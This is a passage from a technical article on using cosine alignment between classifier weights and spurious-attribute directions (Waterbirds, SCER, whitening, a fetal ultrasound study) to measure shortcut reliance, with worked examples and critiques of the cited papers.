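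As with means, the remedy is to balance the groups before fitting the probe or to fit it within a single class, as Kumar and colleagues do to obtain a clean probe for comparison. The table applies the estimates to the two-feature example with 90% agreement, using a least-squares probe because it has a simple formula. Of the weight vectors (2, 1) and (2, 0), only the first uses the background.

| Estimate of the spurious direction | Labels needed | Result | Cosine with (2, 1) | Cosine with (2, 0) |
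|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known coordinate | none | (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0 |
| Pooled difference of means | attribute | (1.6, 2) | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Within-class difference of means | attribute and class | (0, 2) | 0.45 | 0 |
| Probe on correlated data | attribute | (0.24, 0.40) | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Probe on balanced data | attribute and class | (0, 0.5) | 0.45 | 0 |

The estimates from correlated data roughly double the cosine for the classifier that uses the background. More seriously, they give a cosine above 0.5 for the classifier that does not use it.

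Holstege, Wouters and colleagues propose another remedy, which aims to delete the attribute without damaging the class features. They fit a probe for the attribute and a probe for the class together, requiring the two weight vectors to be orthogonal, then remove the directions found and repeat. When the attribute probe is used to measure weight alignment, this constraint nearly determines the result in advance, because a classifier whose weights resemble the class probe will have a cosine near zero with the attribute probe, whatever the true angle between the two properties.

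### Carrying and decoding directions

Even a probe fitted to perfectly balanced data can give a misleading cosine. Its weights form a *decoding direction*, the combination of features that best predicts the attribute. Reliance depends instead on the *carrying direction*, the direction in which the features move when the attribute changes. The two directions coincide in the balanced two-feature example, but not in general.

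The standard account of the difference is from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two sensors. One picks up a signal of interest mixed with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = label + disturbance

x₂ = disturbance

The best classifier has weights (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ equals the label exactly. The feature x₂ contains no information about the label, but it gets as much weight as x₁ because subtracting it cancels the disturbance in x₁.

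If the disturbance is the spurious attribute, the best way to decode it is to read x₂ alone, so the decoding direction is (0, 1). When the disturbance rises by 1, both features rise by 1, so the carrying direction is (1, 1). The table compares the best classifier with a simpler one that uses only x₁.

| Weights | Score | Cosine with decoding direction (0, 1) | Cosine with carrying direction (1, 1) |
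|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | label | −0.71 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | label + disturbance | 0 | 0.71 |

The decoding direction gives the wrong answer for both classifiers. It suggests that the classifier unaffected by the disturbance uses it heavily. The simpler classifier appears not to use it, although a disturbance of −3 changes that classifier's score for a label of +1 to −2 and makes its prediction wrong. The carrying direction gives the right answer for both.

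Haufe and colleagues prove that multiplying decoding weights by the covariance matrix of the features gives a carrying direction. If the label and the disturbance are independent and each have variance 1, that matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by the decoding direction (0, 1) gives the expected carrying direction, (1, 1). The two directions coincide if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rarely true in a trained network.

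The conversion doesn't remove the class-composition problem. For a least-squares probe, the product of the covariance matrix and the weights is proportional to the pooled difference of means. In the earlier table, the probe trained on correlated data has weights (0.24, 0.40), and converting them gives a vector parallel to (1.6, 2). A researcher who starts with a probe therefore has to balance the data first and then convert the weights. Computing a within-class difference of means is a simpler alternative.

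Other authors call the carrying direction a pattern or an encoding direction, and the decoding direction a filter. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) treats the two as separate vectors for each concept in a vision network. According to *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), when the disturbance has a structure that a linear model's weights can cancel, it largely determines the direction of those weights.

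Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured how much this matters in trained networks. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and exchanged body parts of computer-generated birds. Because they had each image with and without the change, they knew the true carrying direction. The difference of means had a higher cosine with that direction than a probe's weights on all three datasets and in all 13 convolutional layers of a standard image network. The probe was better at telling which images contained the change, so Pahde and colleagues still recommend probes for detection tasks.

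To compare choices of background direction, Fel and colleagues trained linear heads on fixed features, using their version of Waterbirds without minority examples, and penalized any change in score along the chosen direction. Worst-group accuracy exceeded 95% with the difference of means, but was only about 61% with Fisher's linear discriminant, which is a decoding direction. Weights at right angles to a decoding direction can still use the background, as the weights (1, 0) do in the disturbance example. A range of directions near the difference of means worked about equally well.

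### Text embeddings

When an attribute has no labeled images, a researcher can estimate u from text if the network is part of a model trained on captioned images, such as CLIP. Such a model maps images and text to vectors in the same space and is trained to give each image a high cosine similarity with its own caption. The researcher can use the text vector for "a photo of water" as u, or subtract the vector for "a photo of a forest" from it. The difference is usually better because it cancels what all text vectors share and image vectors lack. A classifier with its own feature space needs an additional mapping into the shared space, and errors in that mapping affect the cosine.

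Vectors derived from text share the problems of probes. Captions that mention lakes often accompany pictures of ducks, so the vector for "lake" may partly encode ducks, and users normally can't balance the text model's training data to correct this. A text vector is also closer to a decoding direction than to a carrying one, since the model uses it to score how well a picture matches the words. Training doesn't guarantee that adding a lake to a photograph moves its features along the "lake" vector, but comparing a few photographs with and without an added lake is enough for a first check.

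## How the cosine relates to errors on minority groups

Weight alignment describes how strongly a classifier's score responds to the background, but most users care about how many minority examples it gets wrong as a result. If the features are normally distributed within each group, a short calculation connects the two and shows which other quantities affect the errors.

### Group error for a linear classifier

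Suppose that the feature vectors in each of the four groups are normally distributed around that group's mean, with the same covariance matrix Σ in every group. Suppose also that a change of class shifts the mean by the same vector δ_core on both backgrounds, and that a change of background shifts it by the same vector δ_spu in both classes. The second vector is the within-class difference of means, before anyone scales it to unit length. If m is the midpoint of the four means, then the group with label y and attribute a has the mean

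m + ½ y δ_core + ½ a δ_spu

Choose the constant b so that the score is zero at m. The average margin of a group, which is its average score multiplied by its label, is then

½ w · (δ_core + δ_spu) for the majority groups

½ w · (δ_core − δ_spu) for the minority groups

The background adds ½ w · δ_spu to the margin of the majority groups and subtracts the same amount from the margin of the minority groups.

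Individual examples scatter around these averages. A weighted sum of normally distributed features is itself normally distributed, and its variance is wᵀΣw. The classifier makes a mistake when the margin is negative, so with Φ(t) as the probability that a standard normal variable is below t,

minority error = Φ( −w · (δ_core − δ_spu) / (2√(wᵀΣw)) )

The majority error has a plus sign between the two differences.

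In the two-feature example, δ_core is (2, 0), δ_spu is (0, 2) and Σ is the identity matrix. With weights (2, 1), w · δ_core is 4, w · δ_spu is 2 and the standard deviation of the score is √5. The majority margin is 3/√5 = 1.34 standard deviations, which gives an accuracy of 91%. The minority margin is 1/√5 = 0.45 standard deviations, which gives 67%. The table repeats the calculation for other weights.

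| Weights | Cosine with the background axis | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| (2, 1) | 0.45 | 91% | 67% |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 92% | 50% |
| (1, 2) | 0.89 | 91% | 33% |
| (2, −1) | −0.45 | 67% | 91% |

If 95% of the examples are in the majority groups, the weights (2, 1) have an average accuracy of 90%, compared with 84% for a classifier that ignores the background, so training for average accuracy favors a nonzero cosine. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, analyze the same two-feature model with shifts of any size and prove that no linear classifier has a lower worst-group error than one that gives the spurious feature no weight. In one of their examples, the background shifts its feature twice as far as the class shifts the core feature. The best weights for the majority groups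 then misclassify 1.3% of the majority examples and, by the formula above, 91% of the minority examples.

The constant b also affects group errors, but the cosine does not depend on it. About 77% of the Waterbirds training images show landbirds, and a classifier trained on such data may have a constant that favors them. With weights (2, 1) and b = −0.5, accuracy falls from 67% to 59% for waterbirds on land and rises to 75% for landbirds on water.

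### The theorem behind SCER

Park and colleagues turn this calculation into a theorem and base a training method, SCER, on it. Their Gaussian model comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, who used it to compare the worst-group errors of several training methods. The theorem gives the worst-group error as

Φ( ±½ cor(w, δ_spu) ‖δ_spu‖_Σ − ½ cor(w, δ_core) ‖δ_core‖_Σ )

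where ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv) and

cor(w, δ) = (w · δ) / (‖w‖_Σ ‖δ‖_Σ)

The sign is plus when w · δ_spu is positive, because the minority groups then have the higher error, and minus when w · δ_spu is negative, because the majority groups then have the higher error. The paper's main text omits the ½ before the core term, but the appendix proof includes it. Without the ½, the formula would give a minority error of 9% instead of 33% for the weights (2, 1).

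The theorem assumes that the minority groups are almost absent from the training data. Minimizing the cross-entropy loss then gives weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(δ_core + δ_spu). In the two-feature example these are (1, 1), which give chance accuracy on minority examples. The error formula doesn't need this assumption and holds for any weights if the decision boundary passes through the midpoint of the group means. It does require all groups to share a covariance matrix. Park and colleagues support this assumption by citing earlier findings that covariances in deep networks are largely common to all groups and become more alike within classes during training.

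Park and colleagues define cor(w, δ_spu), which they call the "Weight-Spurious Alignment", as an ordinary dot product divided by two lengths that depend on Σ. It can therefore fall outside the range −1 to 1, so it is not a cosine. For example, if the weights are (0, 1), the spurious difference is (0, 2) and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both features, then the dot product is 2, ‖w‖_Σ is 0.5 and ‖δ_spu‖_Σ is 1, which makes cor(w, δ_spu) equal to 4.

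The theorem is still correct, because it multiplies cor(w, δ_spu) by ‖δ_spu‖_Σ and this length cancels:

cor(w, δ_spu) ‖δ_spu‖_Σ = (w · δ_spu) / √(wᵀΣw)

The right-hand side is the quantity in the derivation above, but the two factors on the left are hard to interpret separately. For example, more noise in the background feature increases the magnitude term even though it makes the background harder to detect.

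The training loss that Park and colleagues print also differs from the theorem. The proof uses signed differences of means, but the loss uses the absolute values mentioned earlier, which turn a shift of (1, −1) into (1, 1). The loss would therefore penalize a classifier with weights (1, 1), whose score is unaffected by the background shift, but not one with weights (1, −1), whose score changes by 2. In general, the cosine between a vector and its absolute value is the share of squared length in its positive coordinates minus the share in its negative ones. If a background lowers about as many features as it raises, this cosine is close to zero.

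The loss also averages the correlation over the class vectors, whereas the theorem has a single w. In the two-feature example, the waterbird vector (1, 0.5) and the landbird vector (−1, −0.5) have correlations of 0.45 and −0.45 with the background, which average to zero. This happens in any two-class head whose weight vectors are opposite.

The loss uses the covariance of all the feature vectors, which includes the distances between group means. In the two-feature example, with 95% agreement between class and background, this covariance matrix has rows (2, 0.9) and (0.9, 2). Using this matrix in the error formula gives a minority accuracy of 61% for the weights (2, 1), but the correct value is 67%.

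SCER nevertheless performed well. It adds penalties for these terms to group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that gives more weight to groups with high losses. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training, 78.6% for group DRO and 91.0% for retraining the head on balanced data. Its advantage was larger on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose color predicts their class. When color and class agreed in 99% of training images, SCER reached 56.0% and the next best method 47.5%. With one of the four groups missing from training, the figures were 59.6% and 44.1%.

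Experiments with parts of the method give the theory some support. On ColorMNIST with 95% agreement, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% without the penalties, 71.6% with either one and 72.8% with both. Using ordinary vector lengths instead of covariance norms gave 70.0%, so the penalties helped only when they took the covariance into account. These results come from one dataset, with three runs per setting. In plots by Park and colleagues, worst-group accuracy also fell as the spurious term increased and rose with the core term, as the theorem predicts. But because the printed loss differs from the theorem, these results do not show how accurately the formula predicts a particular network's errors.

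### When the plain cosine is enough

The plain cosine tracks the effect of the background if the noise has the same variance σ² in every feature and no correlation between features. Then √(wᵀΣw) is σ‖w‖, and the majority margin exceeds the minority margin, in standard deviations, by

(w · δ_spu) / (σ‖w‖) = (‖δ_spu‖ / σ) cos(w, δ_spu)

If the classifiers being compared also have the same ‖δ_spu‖ and σ, doubling the cosine doubles the difference in margins. For the weights (2, 1), the difference is 2 × 0.447 = 0.89, which matches 1.34 − 0.45. Heads trained on the same fixed features share both quantities, so comparing them requires only the assumption about the noise. The accuracies also depend on the core term.

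Real features have different scales, and this can make the cosine misleading. Multiplying the background feature of the two-feature example by 5 and dividing its weight by 5 leaves every score unchanged, so the accuracies are still 91% and 67%. But the weights are now (2, 0.2), and their cosine with the background axis is 0.2/√4.04, or about 0.10. Dividing the feature by 5 and multiplying its weight by 5 would give a cosine of 0.93. Rescaling the feature in this way can give the classifier any cosine strictly between 0 and 1. The "correlation" of Park and colleagues changes even more. Multiplying the feature by 5 lowers it from 0.45 to 0.018 and raises the magnitude term from 2 to 50, although their product stays at 0.89.

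The cosine can also stay the same while the errors change. Suppose the background shifts its feature by only a tenth as much, so that x_spu = 0.1a + noise. The direction of the shift is still (0, 1), so the cosine for the weights (2, 1) is still 0.45. The margins are now 2.1/√5 and 1.9/√5, which give accuracies of 82.6% and 80.2%, and the gap between the groups falls from about 24 percentage points to about 2. The classifier gives the feature as much weight as before, but the background now has little effect on the feature. A network that barely encodes the background can therefore have the same cosine as one that makes many mistakes because of it.

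### The whitened cosine

Whitening removes the dependence on scale. It transforms the features so that each has unit variance and no two are correlated:

z̃ = Σ^(−1/2) z

To keep the scores the same, the weights must change in the opposite way, to w̃ = Σ^(1/2) w, so that w̃ · z̃ = w · z. A spurious difference is a movement of the features, so it changes as they do, to δ̃ = Σ^(−1/2) δ. The ordinary cosine of w̃ and δ̃ is the *whitened cosine*:

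(w · δ) / ( √(wᵀΣw) √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) )

In the rescaled example, w is (2, 0.2), δ is (0, 10), and the variances are 1 and 25. The dot product is 2. The first square root is √(4 + 0.04 × 25) = √5, and the second is √(100/25) = 2. The whitened cosine is 2/(2√5) ≈ 0.45, as it was before rescaling. Any invertible linear change of coordinates leaves the whitened cosine unchanged if the weights are adjusted to preserve the scores, because the dot product and both square roots keep their values.

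*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) observes that a cosine always depends on the choice of coordinates, and treats whitening as one conventional choice among many. Whitening is a natural choice here because it makes the length of the weight vector equal to the standard deviation of the score, √(wᵀΣw).

The second square root, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), is the Mahalanobis distance between the two backgrounds, or the size of the shift in units of the noise. Multiplying the whitened cosine by this distance gives the difference between the majority and minority margins. The table compares these measures for the weights (2, 1) and their variants. The last row shows the earlier classifier with weights (2, 1, 10). Its third feature is always zero, so it has no variance and whitening drops it.

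| Case | Plain cosine | Whitened cosine | Mahalanobis distance | Product of the last two | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.89 | 24 points |
| Background feature × 5, weight ÷ 5 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.89 | 24 points |
| Background shift ÷ 10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 2 points |
| Weight of 10 on a constant feature | 0.10 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.89 | 24 points |

The whitened cosine corrects the second and fourth rows, but correcting the third also requires the distance. The product of the two is easier to compute than either factor. It equals the difference between the average scores of waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a group, which is (3 − 1)/√5 = 0.89 in the original example. A researcher with labeled groups can calculate it from the scores alone, without inverting a covariance matrix.

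Whitening also reconciles the carrying and decoding directions. If a probe's weight vector u is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, the whitened cosine of w with δ is equal to

(wᵀΣu) / ( √(wᵀΣw) √(uᵀΣu) )

In the earlier example with two sensors and a disturbance, the plain cosine gave opposite results for the two directions. For either direction, the whitened cosine is 0 for the classifier that cancels the disturbance and 0.71 for the one that does not. However, the formula must fit the type of vector, because treating probe weights as a movement of the features would reintroduce the earlier error.

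*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses this second formula, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, to compare pairs of probes in a language model. The measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe from one domain worked in another, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The feature vectors had 8,192 dimensions, but most of their variance lay in fewer than 100, so the plain cosine gave thousands of directions that hardly affected any score as much importance as the others. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) develops the theory, which assumes that the scores within each class are normally distributed. This held for most of the directions tested, but the paper's tests cover only two-class probes in language models.

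The whitened cosine depends on which covariance matrix is used. The error formula requires the covariance within groups, but many studies use the covariance of the whole dataset. In the two-feature example, when class and background agree 95% of the time, using the whole-dataset covariance lowers the whitened cosine from 0.45 to 0.34. Yao and colleagues use a related ratio, with Σ⁻¹ in its numerator, to compare the core difference with the overall difference between the class means. If the lengths in its denominator are also computed with Σ⁻¹, the ratio is a whitened cosine between two differences of means. It therefore describes the bias in a dataset rather than a classifier's use of that bias. In the two-feature example, this cosine is 1 when class and background are uncorrelated and 0.74 when they agree 95% of the time.

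### Training on whitened features

The whitened cosine of a finished classifier does not depend on the scale of the features, but training does. Holstege and colleagues, in their 2026 study of whitening, show why a maximum-margin classifier, which long training on separable data approaches, favors features with high variance. Let λ_k be the variance of the data along the k-th principal component and v_k the classifier's weight on that component after whitening. The squared length of the original weight vector is then

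‖w‖² = v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …

The maximum-margin classifier keeps this length as small as the margins allow. Using a component with a large variance adds little to the length, so the classifier favors such components. In the rescaled two-feature example, the weight on the background adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared length instead of 1, for the same effect on the scores. An ordinary penalty on squared weights also favors high-variance components. Whitening before training removes this advantage by setting all the variances to 1.

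Standardization gives each feature unit variance but does not remove correlations between features, so several correlated features can still form a direction of high variance.

Holstege and colleagues tested the idea in the simulation described earlier, where the spurious attribute agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and 50% of the test examples. The noise in the core feature had a standard deviation of only 0.1, and the spurious feature was the same kind of signal multiplied by γ = 5. With fewer noise features than training examples, whitening gave almost perfect accuracy in every group. With more noise features than training examples, it still did much better than ordinary training. Whitening with the raw sample covariance failed when there were about as many noise features as training examples, because some directions then had almost no variance in the sample and whitening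 magnified them enormously. An estimator that adjusts each sample variance avoided this problem. The same problem can also affect a whitened cosine computed from a few thousand images with 2,048 features.

A theorem gives the weights that the whitened classifier approaches when the number of noise features grows in a fixed proportion to the number of examples and exceeds it. With σ² as the noise variance of the core and unscaled spurious features, ρ as the correlation between label and attribute, and ζ = 1 + σ², the weights in the original coordinates are

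core: (ζ − ρ²) / (ζ² − ρ²)

spurious: ρσ² / (γ(ζ² − ρ²))

The spurious weight is proportional to 1/γ. If the spurious feature becomes five times as large, its weight falls to one fifth, and its contribution to the score does not change. In the simulation, the weight is 0.97 on the core feature and 0.004 on the spurious feature. A change of class therefore moves the average score by 1.95, while a change of the attribute moves it by only 0.04.

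The result is so favorable because the core feature has very little noise. With the two-feature example's noise variance of 1 and 95% agreement, the same formulas give weights of 0.37 on the core feature and 0.28/γ on the spurious one. For γ = 1, the cosine with the spurious axis is 0.60, ignoring the noise features, and minority accuracy is only 58%. For γ = 5, the plain cosine falls to 0.15, although the classifier relies on the attribute just as much. Whitening removes the advantage a feature gets from its scale, but a spurious feature that helps predict noisy labels or compensates for a noisy core feature will still receive weight.

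Holstege and colleagues then fitted linear classifiers to the features of trained networks. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points compared with standardization. It also significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where negation words accompany contradictions between sentences. Whitening reduced the classifier's dependence on high-variance directions there too, but the negation words may not lie along those directions, and a classifier may need the words to judge some sentences correctly.

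Whitening had mixed results when combined with other remedies. It improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds even when the researchers fitted the head to balanced data, but most differences on the other datasets were insignificant. Combined with one method that removes suspect features, it lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points. These experiments support the claim that feature scale influences which shortcuts a head learns. They do not test whether the whitened cosine predicts group errors, because they measured accuracy and the variance along each classifier's weight vector, not the vector's cosine with a background direction.

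## Comparing classification heads: the fetal ultrasound study

Hospitals use many models of ultrasound scanner, and a neural network can often recognize the scanner from the image. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (Wong, Pegios and colleagues, posted December 2025, published July 2026) uses weight alignment to check whether a diagnostic network relies on this information. The main dataset contains 8,007 fetal ultrasound images. The task is to identify which of four standard planes (head, abdomen, femur or thorax) each one shows, and the scanner is the spurious attribute.

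### From a trained network to a matrix of cosines

The researchers first train a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, to classify the planes. They then freeze the feature extractor's weights and fit a new linear head for each of the other attributes, such as the scanner, the hospital and the mother's age. They divide continuous attributes into bins so that every head is a classifier. They also train a multi-task network to predict the plane and all the other attributes at the same time, which encourages its features to carry as much scanner information as possible.

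Next, they compute the feature vectors of all the training images and find their principal components. They keep enough components to cover 99% of the variance, but never fewer than 50. If the rows of a matrix P are these components, a head with weights W becomes

W′ = W Pᵀ

The last step is to compute the cosine for every pair of projected weight vectors, such as those for "femur" and "Voluson S", one of the three scanners. The paper shows the resulting matrix as a heatmap.

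The projection removes weights on directions in which the features hardly vary, and this can change the sign of the cosine. Suppose three components have variances of 1, 1 and 0.01, and the plane and scanner vectors are (1, 1, 3) and (1, 1, −3). Their cosine is −7/11, or −0.64. The first two components cover 99.5% of the variance, so the 99% rule drops the third, and the cosine becomes 1. The whitened cosine over all three components is 0.91, so dropping the third component gives the better answer in this case.

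The minimum of 50 components has the opposite effect. If 20 components already cover 99% of the variance, the rule adds 30 more that together cover less than 1%, yet each counts as much in the cosine as each of the first 20. If the weights on the added components are unrelated but have the same average size, a cosine of 0.5 falls to 0.2. The number of components can therefore change the cosine substantially, and the paper's appendix plots the cosines against it for both kinds of network.

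### What counts as a large cosine

Two unrelated vectors rarely have a cosine of exactly zero. Suppose one vector has length 1 and a random direction in d dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that the other vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0, variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d.

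*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the full distribution of cosines for random pairs and sets a threshold at three standard deviations, which includes over 99.7% of pairs. Real vectors can come close to this distribution. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) reports the cosines of 10,000 random pairs of 300-dimensional embeddings, transformed so that their components have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The variance of the cosines was 1/310, and the predicted value was 1/300.

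The table shows the implications for the ultrasound study. Its last column is calculated by assuming that the 12 plane-scanner pairs are independent.

| Dimensions | Standard deviation | Exceeded by 5% of random pairs | Exceeded by the largest of 12 pairs in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 252 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

All limits in the table are for absolute cosines. A cosine of 0.3 would be extremely unusual among 2,048 raw features but fairly ordinary after a projection to 50 components. In the two-feature example, the classifier with weights (2, 1) has a cosine of 0.45, and about 70% of random directions in two dimensions have an absolute cosine at least that large. In 2,048 dimensions, the same value is 20 standard deviations from zero.

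The darkest cell in a heatmap is the largest of many values. With 50 components, the largest of 12 cosines between unrelated directions has a median absolute value of 0.27. An attribute with ten bins has 40 cosines with the four planes, which raises the median to 0.34. Attributes with more classes therefore look more aligned even when they are unrelated to the task.

The 1/√d rule also assumes that all directions are equally likely. Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023), in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*, show that the distribution changes with the covariance of the data. If the coordinates of the random vectors have variances λ₁, …, λ_d, the variance of the cosine is roughly

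(λ₁² + … + λ_d²) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)²

This equals 1/d when the variances are equal and is larger otherwise. For example, if 5 of 50 coordinates have a variance of 10 and the other 45 have a variance of 1, the standard deviation rises from 0.14 to about 0.25. Trained heads may well be uneven in this way, because gradient descent builds them from feature vectors, which vary much more along some directions than others.

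A researcher can avoid such assumptions by measuring a null distribution, which is the distribution of the cosine when the two heads are unrelated. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* does this with heads from separately trained networks. The features of two such networks have largely unrelated coordinates, so any alignment should be accidental. But two heads on the same network share its high-variance directions, and this alone may give them larger cosines, so the null distribution may be too narrow. Shuffling the scanner labels and refitting the scanner head on the same features would be a closer comparison.

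The study also examines the effect of the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Averaging the cosines over seeds reduces the effect of chance if they keep their signs. For unrelated vectors with 50 components, the average signed cosine over five seeds has a standard deviation of 0.06, while the average absolute cosine stays near 0.11 however many seeds are used.

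### Scanner and fetal plane

The frozen network's features contained scanner information, but its plane vectors had consistently low cosines with the scanner vectors. The scanner head had an accuracy of 76.8% (the most common scanner accounts for 42% of the images) and an AUROC of 91.4. AUROC is the probability, here in percent, that a head scores a random image from a class higher than a random image from outside it, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the multi-task network, scanner accuracy rose to 96.9% and AUROC to 99.7, but the cosines between the plane and scanner vectors remained low.

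This result is reasonable because a shortcut would have helped little on this dataset. Always guessing "head" would be right for 34% of the images, and guessing each scanner's most common plane would do no better, since that plane is "head" for every scanner. To check that the cosine would detect a shortcut, the researchers discarded images until most images of each plane came from a single scanner.

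| Dataset and scanner | Abdomen | Head | Femur | Thorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, Voluson S | 717 | 1,018 | 760 | 855 |
| Full, V830 | 333 | 805 | 315 | 602 |
| Full, Voluson E10 | 658 | 888 | 533 | 523 |
| Biased, Voluson S | 150 | 150 | 700 | 700 |
| Biased, V830 | 150 | 700 | 150 | 150 |
| Biased, Voluson E10 | 658 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The biased dataset has 3,958 images. The cosines between plane and scanner vectors rose noticeably in the network trained only on planes and much more in the multi-task network. The researchers conclude that the networks had learned the shortcut and that a high cosine reliably indicates one.

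The scanner heads could also have learned anatomy, as in the earlier examples of probes on correlated data, and this might explain the rise. They were trained on the same biased images, in which the plane alone predicts the scanner in 2,758 cases, or 70%. In the network trained only on planes, the scanner head's accuracy was 80.0%, only ten points above what anatomy alone would achieve if the test images had the same mix. On the full dataset, the head reached 76.8%, compared with 42% for anatomy alone.

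The counts show how large this effect could be. Imagine a network whose features encode the plane and nothing else, with the four plane means equally far apart and each class vector pointing from the overall center to its own mean. Estimate each scanner's direction as the mean feature vector of its images minus the mean of all images. The biased dataset then gives these cosines:

| Scanner | Abdomen | Head | Femur | Thorax |
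|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluson S | −0.56 | −0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| V830 | −0.31 | 1.00 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Voluson E10 | 1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

This network's features contain no information about the scanner, so it cannot use the scanner, yet two of the cosines are almost exactly 1. The study's networks did encode the scanner, which should make their cosines smaller than these. But one would expect the cosine to rise under bias whether or not a network uses a shortcut.

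The researchers acknowledge part of this problem, writing that the cosine does not show whether the network uses the scanner to predict the plane or the plane has become predictive of the scanner because of the bias. Only the first would be a shortcut, so this is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the networks adopted one. Fitting the scanner heads to balanced images, while leaving the biased plane classifier unchanged, would distinguish the two possibilities.

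The study does not report how often the biased networks failed on images of a plane from a scanner other than its main one, but their overall accuracies set an upper limit. The network trained only on planes classified 98.3% of the biased dataset's test images correctly, compared with 99.0% for a network trained and tested on a balanced dataset. (The paper also lists an AUROC of 75.0 for these classifiers, which does not fit such high accuracies, although averaging three perfect scores and a zero would produce it.) Images from a scanner other than the plane's main one make up 30% of the biased dataset (1,200 images). If the test images had the same mix and every error fell on such images, the error rate among them would be 1.7/30, or about 6%. For the multi-task network, with an accuracy of 95.9%, the limit is about 14%.

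The networks therefore classified most mismatched images correctly. They may still have relied on the scanner a little, if it shifted their scores without pushing them across the decision boundary. A rule based on the scanner alone would be right for only 52% of the biased images, whereas the anatomy evidently identifies the plane almost perfectly, so using the scanner as well would have helped little.

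The researchers could easily have run a more precise test. They discarded 4,049 images to create the bias, and 3,729 of these show a plane on a scanner other than that plane's main one. After excluding any images from patients in the training set, they could have used the rest of the 3,729 to measure directly how much the supposed shortcut reduced accuracy.

### The preterm-birth network

The researchers then examined SA-SonoNet, the network that predicts preterm birth from images of the cervix. *Leveraging Shape and Spatial Information for Spontaneous Preterm Birth Prediction* (Pegios, Sejer and colleagues, 2023) presented its design, which uses an outline of the anatomy and the pixel spacing (the physical size of a pixel) in addition to the image. Its AUROC for preterm birth was 73.9 in the new study.

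The cosine similarity between another head's weights and SA-SonoNet's vector of 252 ones is the sum of that head's weights divided by the product of √252 and their Euclidean norm. Its absolute value is large when most of the weights have the same sign, and it is zero when the positive and negative weights cancel.

| Attribute | AUROC of its head | Alignment with the preterm-birth vector |
|---|---|---|
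| Birth weight | 61.2 | strong |
| Cervical length | 80.0 | moderate |
| Pixel spacing | 95 | moderate |
| Scanner | 77.2 | weak |

The first version of the paper took the strong alignment with birth weight as a sign that the network used clinically meaningful features, because babies born early tend to be light. The revised version dismisses this cosine because the birth-weight head predicts poorly. The abstract of the published version instead gives cervical length as its example of a clinically relevant factor.

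The dismissal rests on a sound rule. The cosine is informative only if the head's weights represent the attribute, and a head that cannot predict the attribute offers no evidence that they do. AUROC is a better check than accuracy because a head can achieve high accuracy by nearly always choosing the most common group. On the full fetal dataset, the ethnicity head had an accuracy of 85.9% but an AUROC of only 58.8. The heads for the mother's age and smoking status had AUROCs of 50.8, so their cosines would be uninformative whether high or low.

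But a weak head doesn't explain the strong birth-weight cosine, because random errors in 50 or more dimensions usually produce small cosines. More likely, the head reused the preterm-birth prediction. Since early babies are lighter, a head that reproduced SA-SonoNet's score would predict birth weight slightly better than chance, and its weights would lie along the vector of ones. The cervical-length head may partly do the same, since a short cervix is a known risk factor for preterm birth, so its moderate cosine does not prove that the network measures the cervix.

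The rule should also apply to low cosines. The scanner head was not very accurate either, at 56.3% with a spread of 6.4 points, whereas a separate network trained only to recognize the scanner from cervix images reached 97.4%. The head may have missed much of the scanner information in the features. If its direction had a cosine of 0.5 with the best scanner direction and its errors were random, a true cosine of 0.4 would appear as about 0.2.

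The pixel spacing result complicates the claim that SA-SonoNet ignores how an image was acquired. Pixel spacing has a legitimate use, because a network needs it to convert distances on the screen into millimeters. But spacing also depends on the equipment and its settings, so a network could detect differences between hospitals or machines through the spacing even if its cosine with the scanner head remained small.

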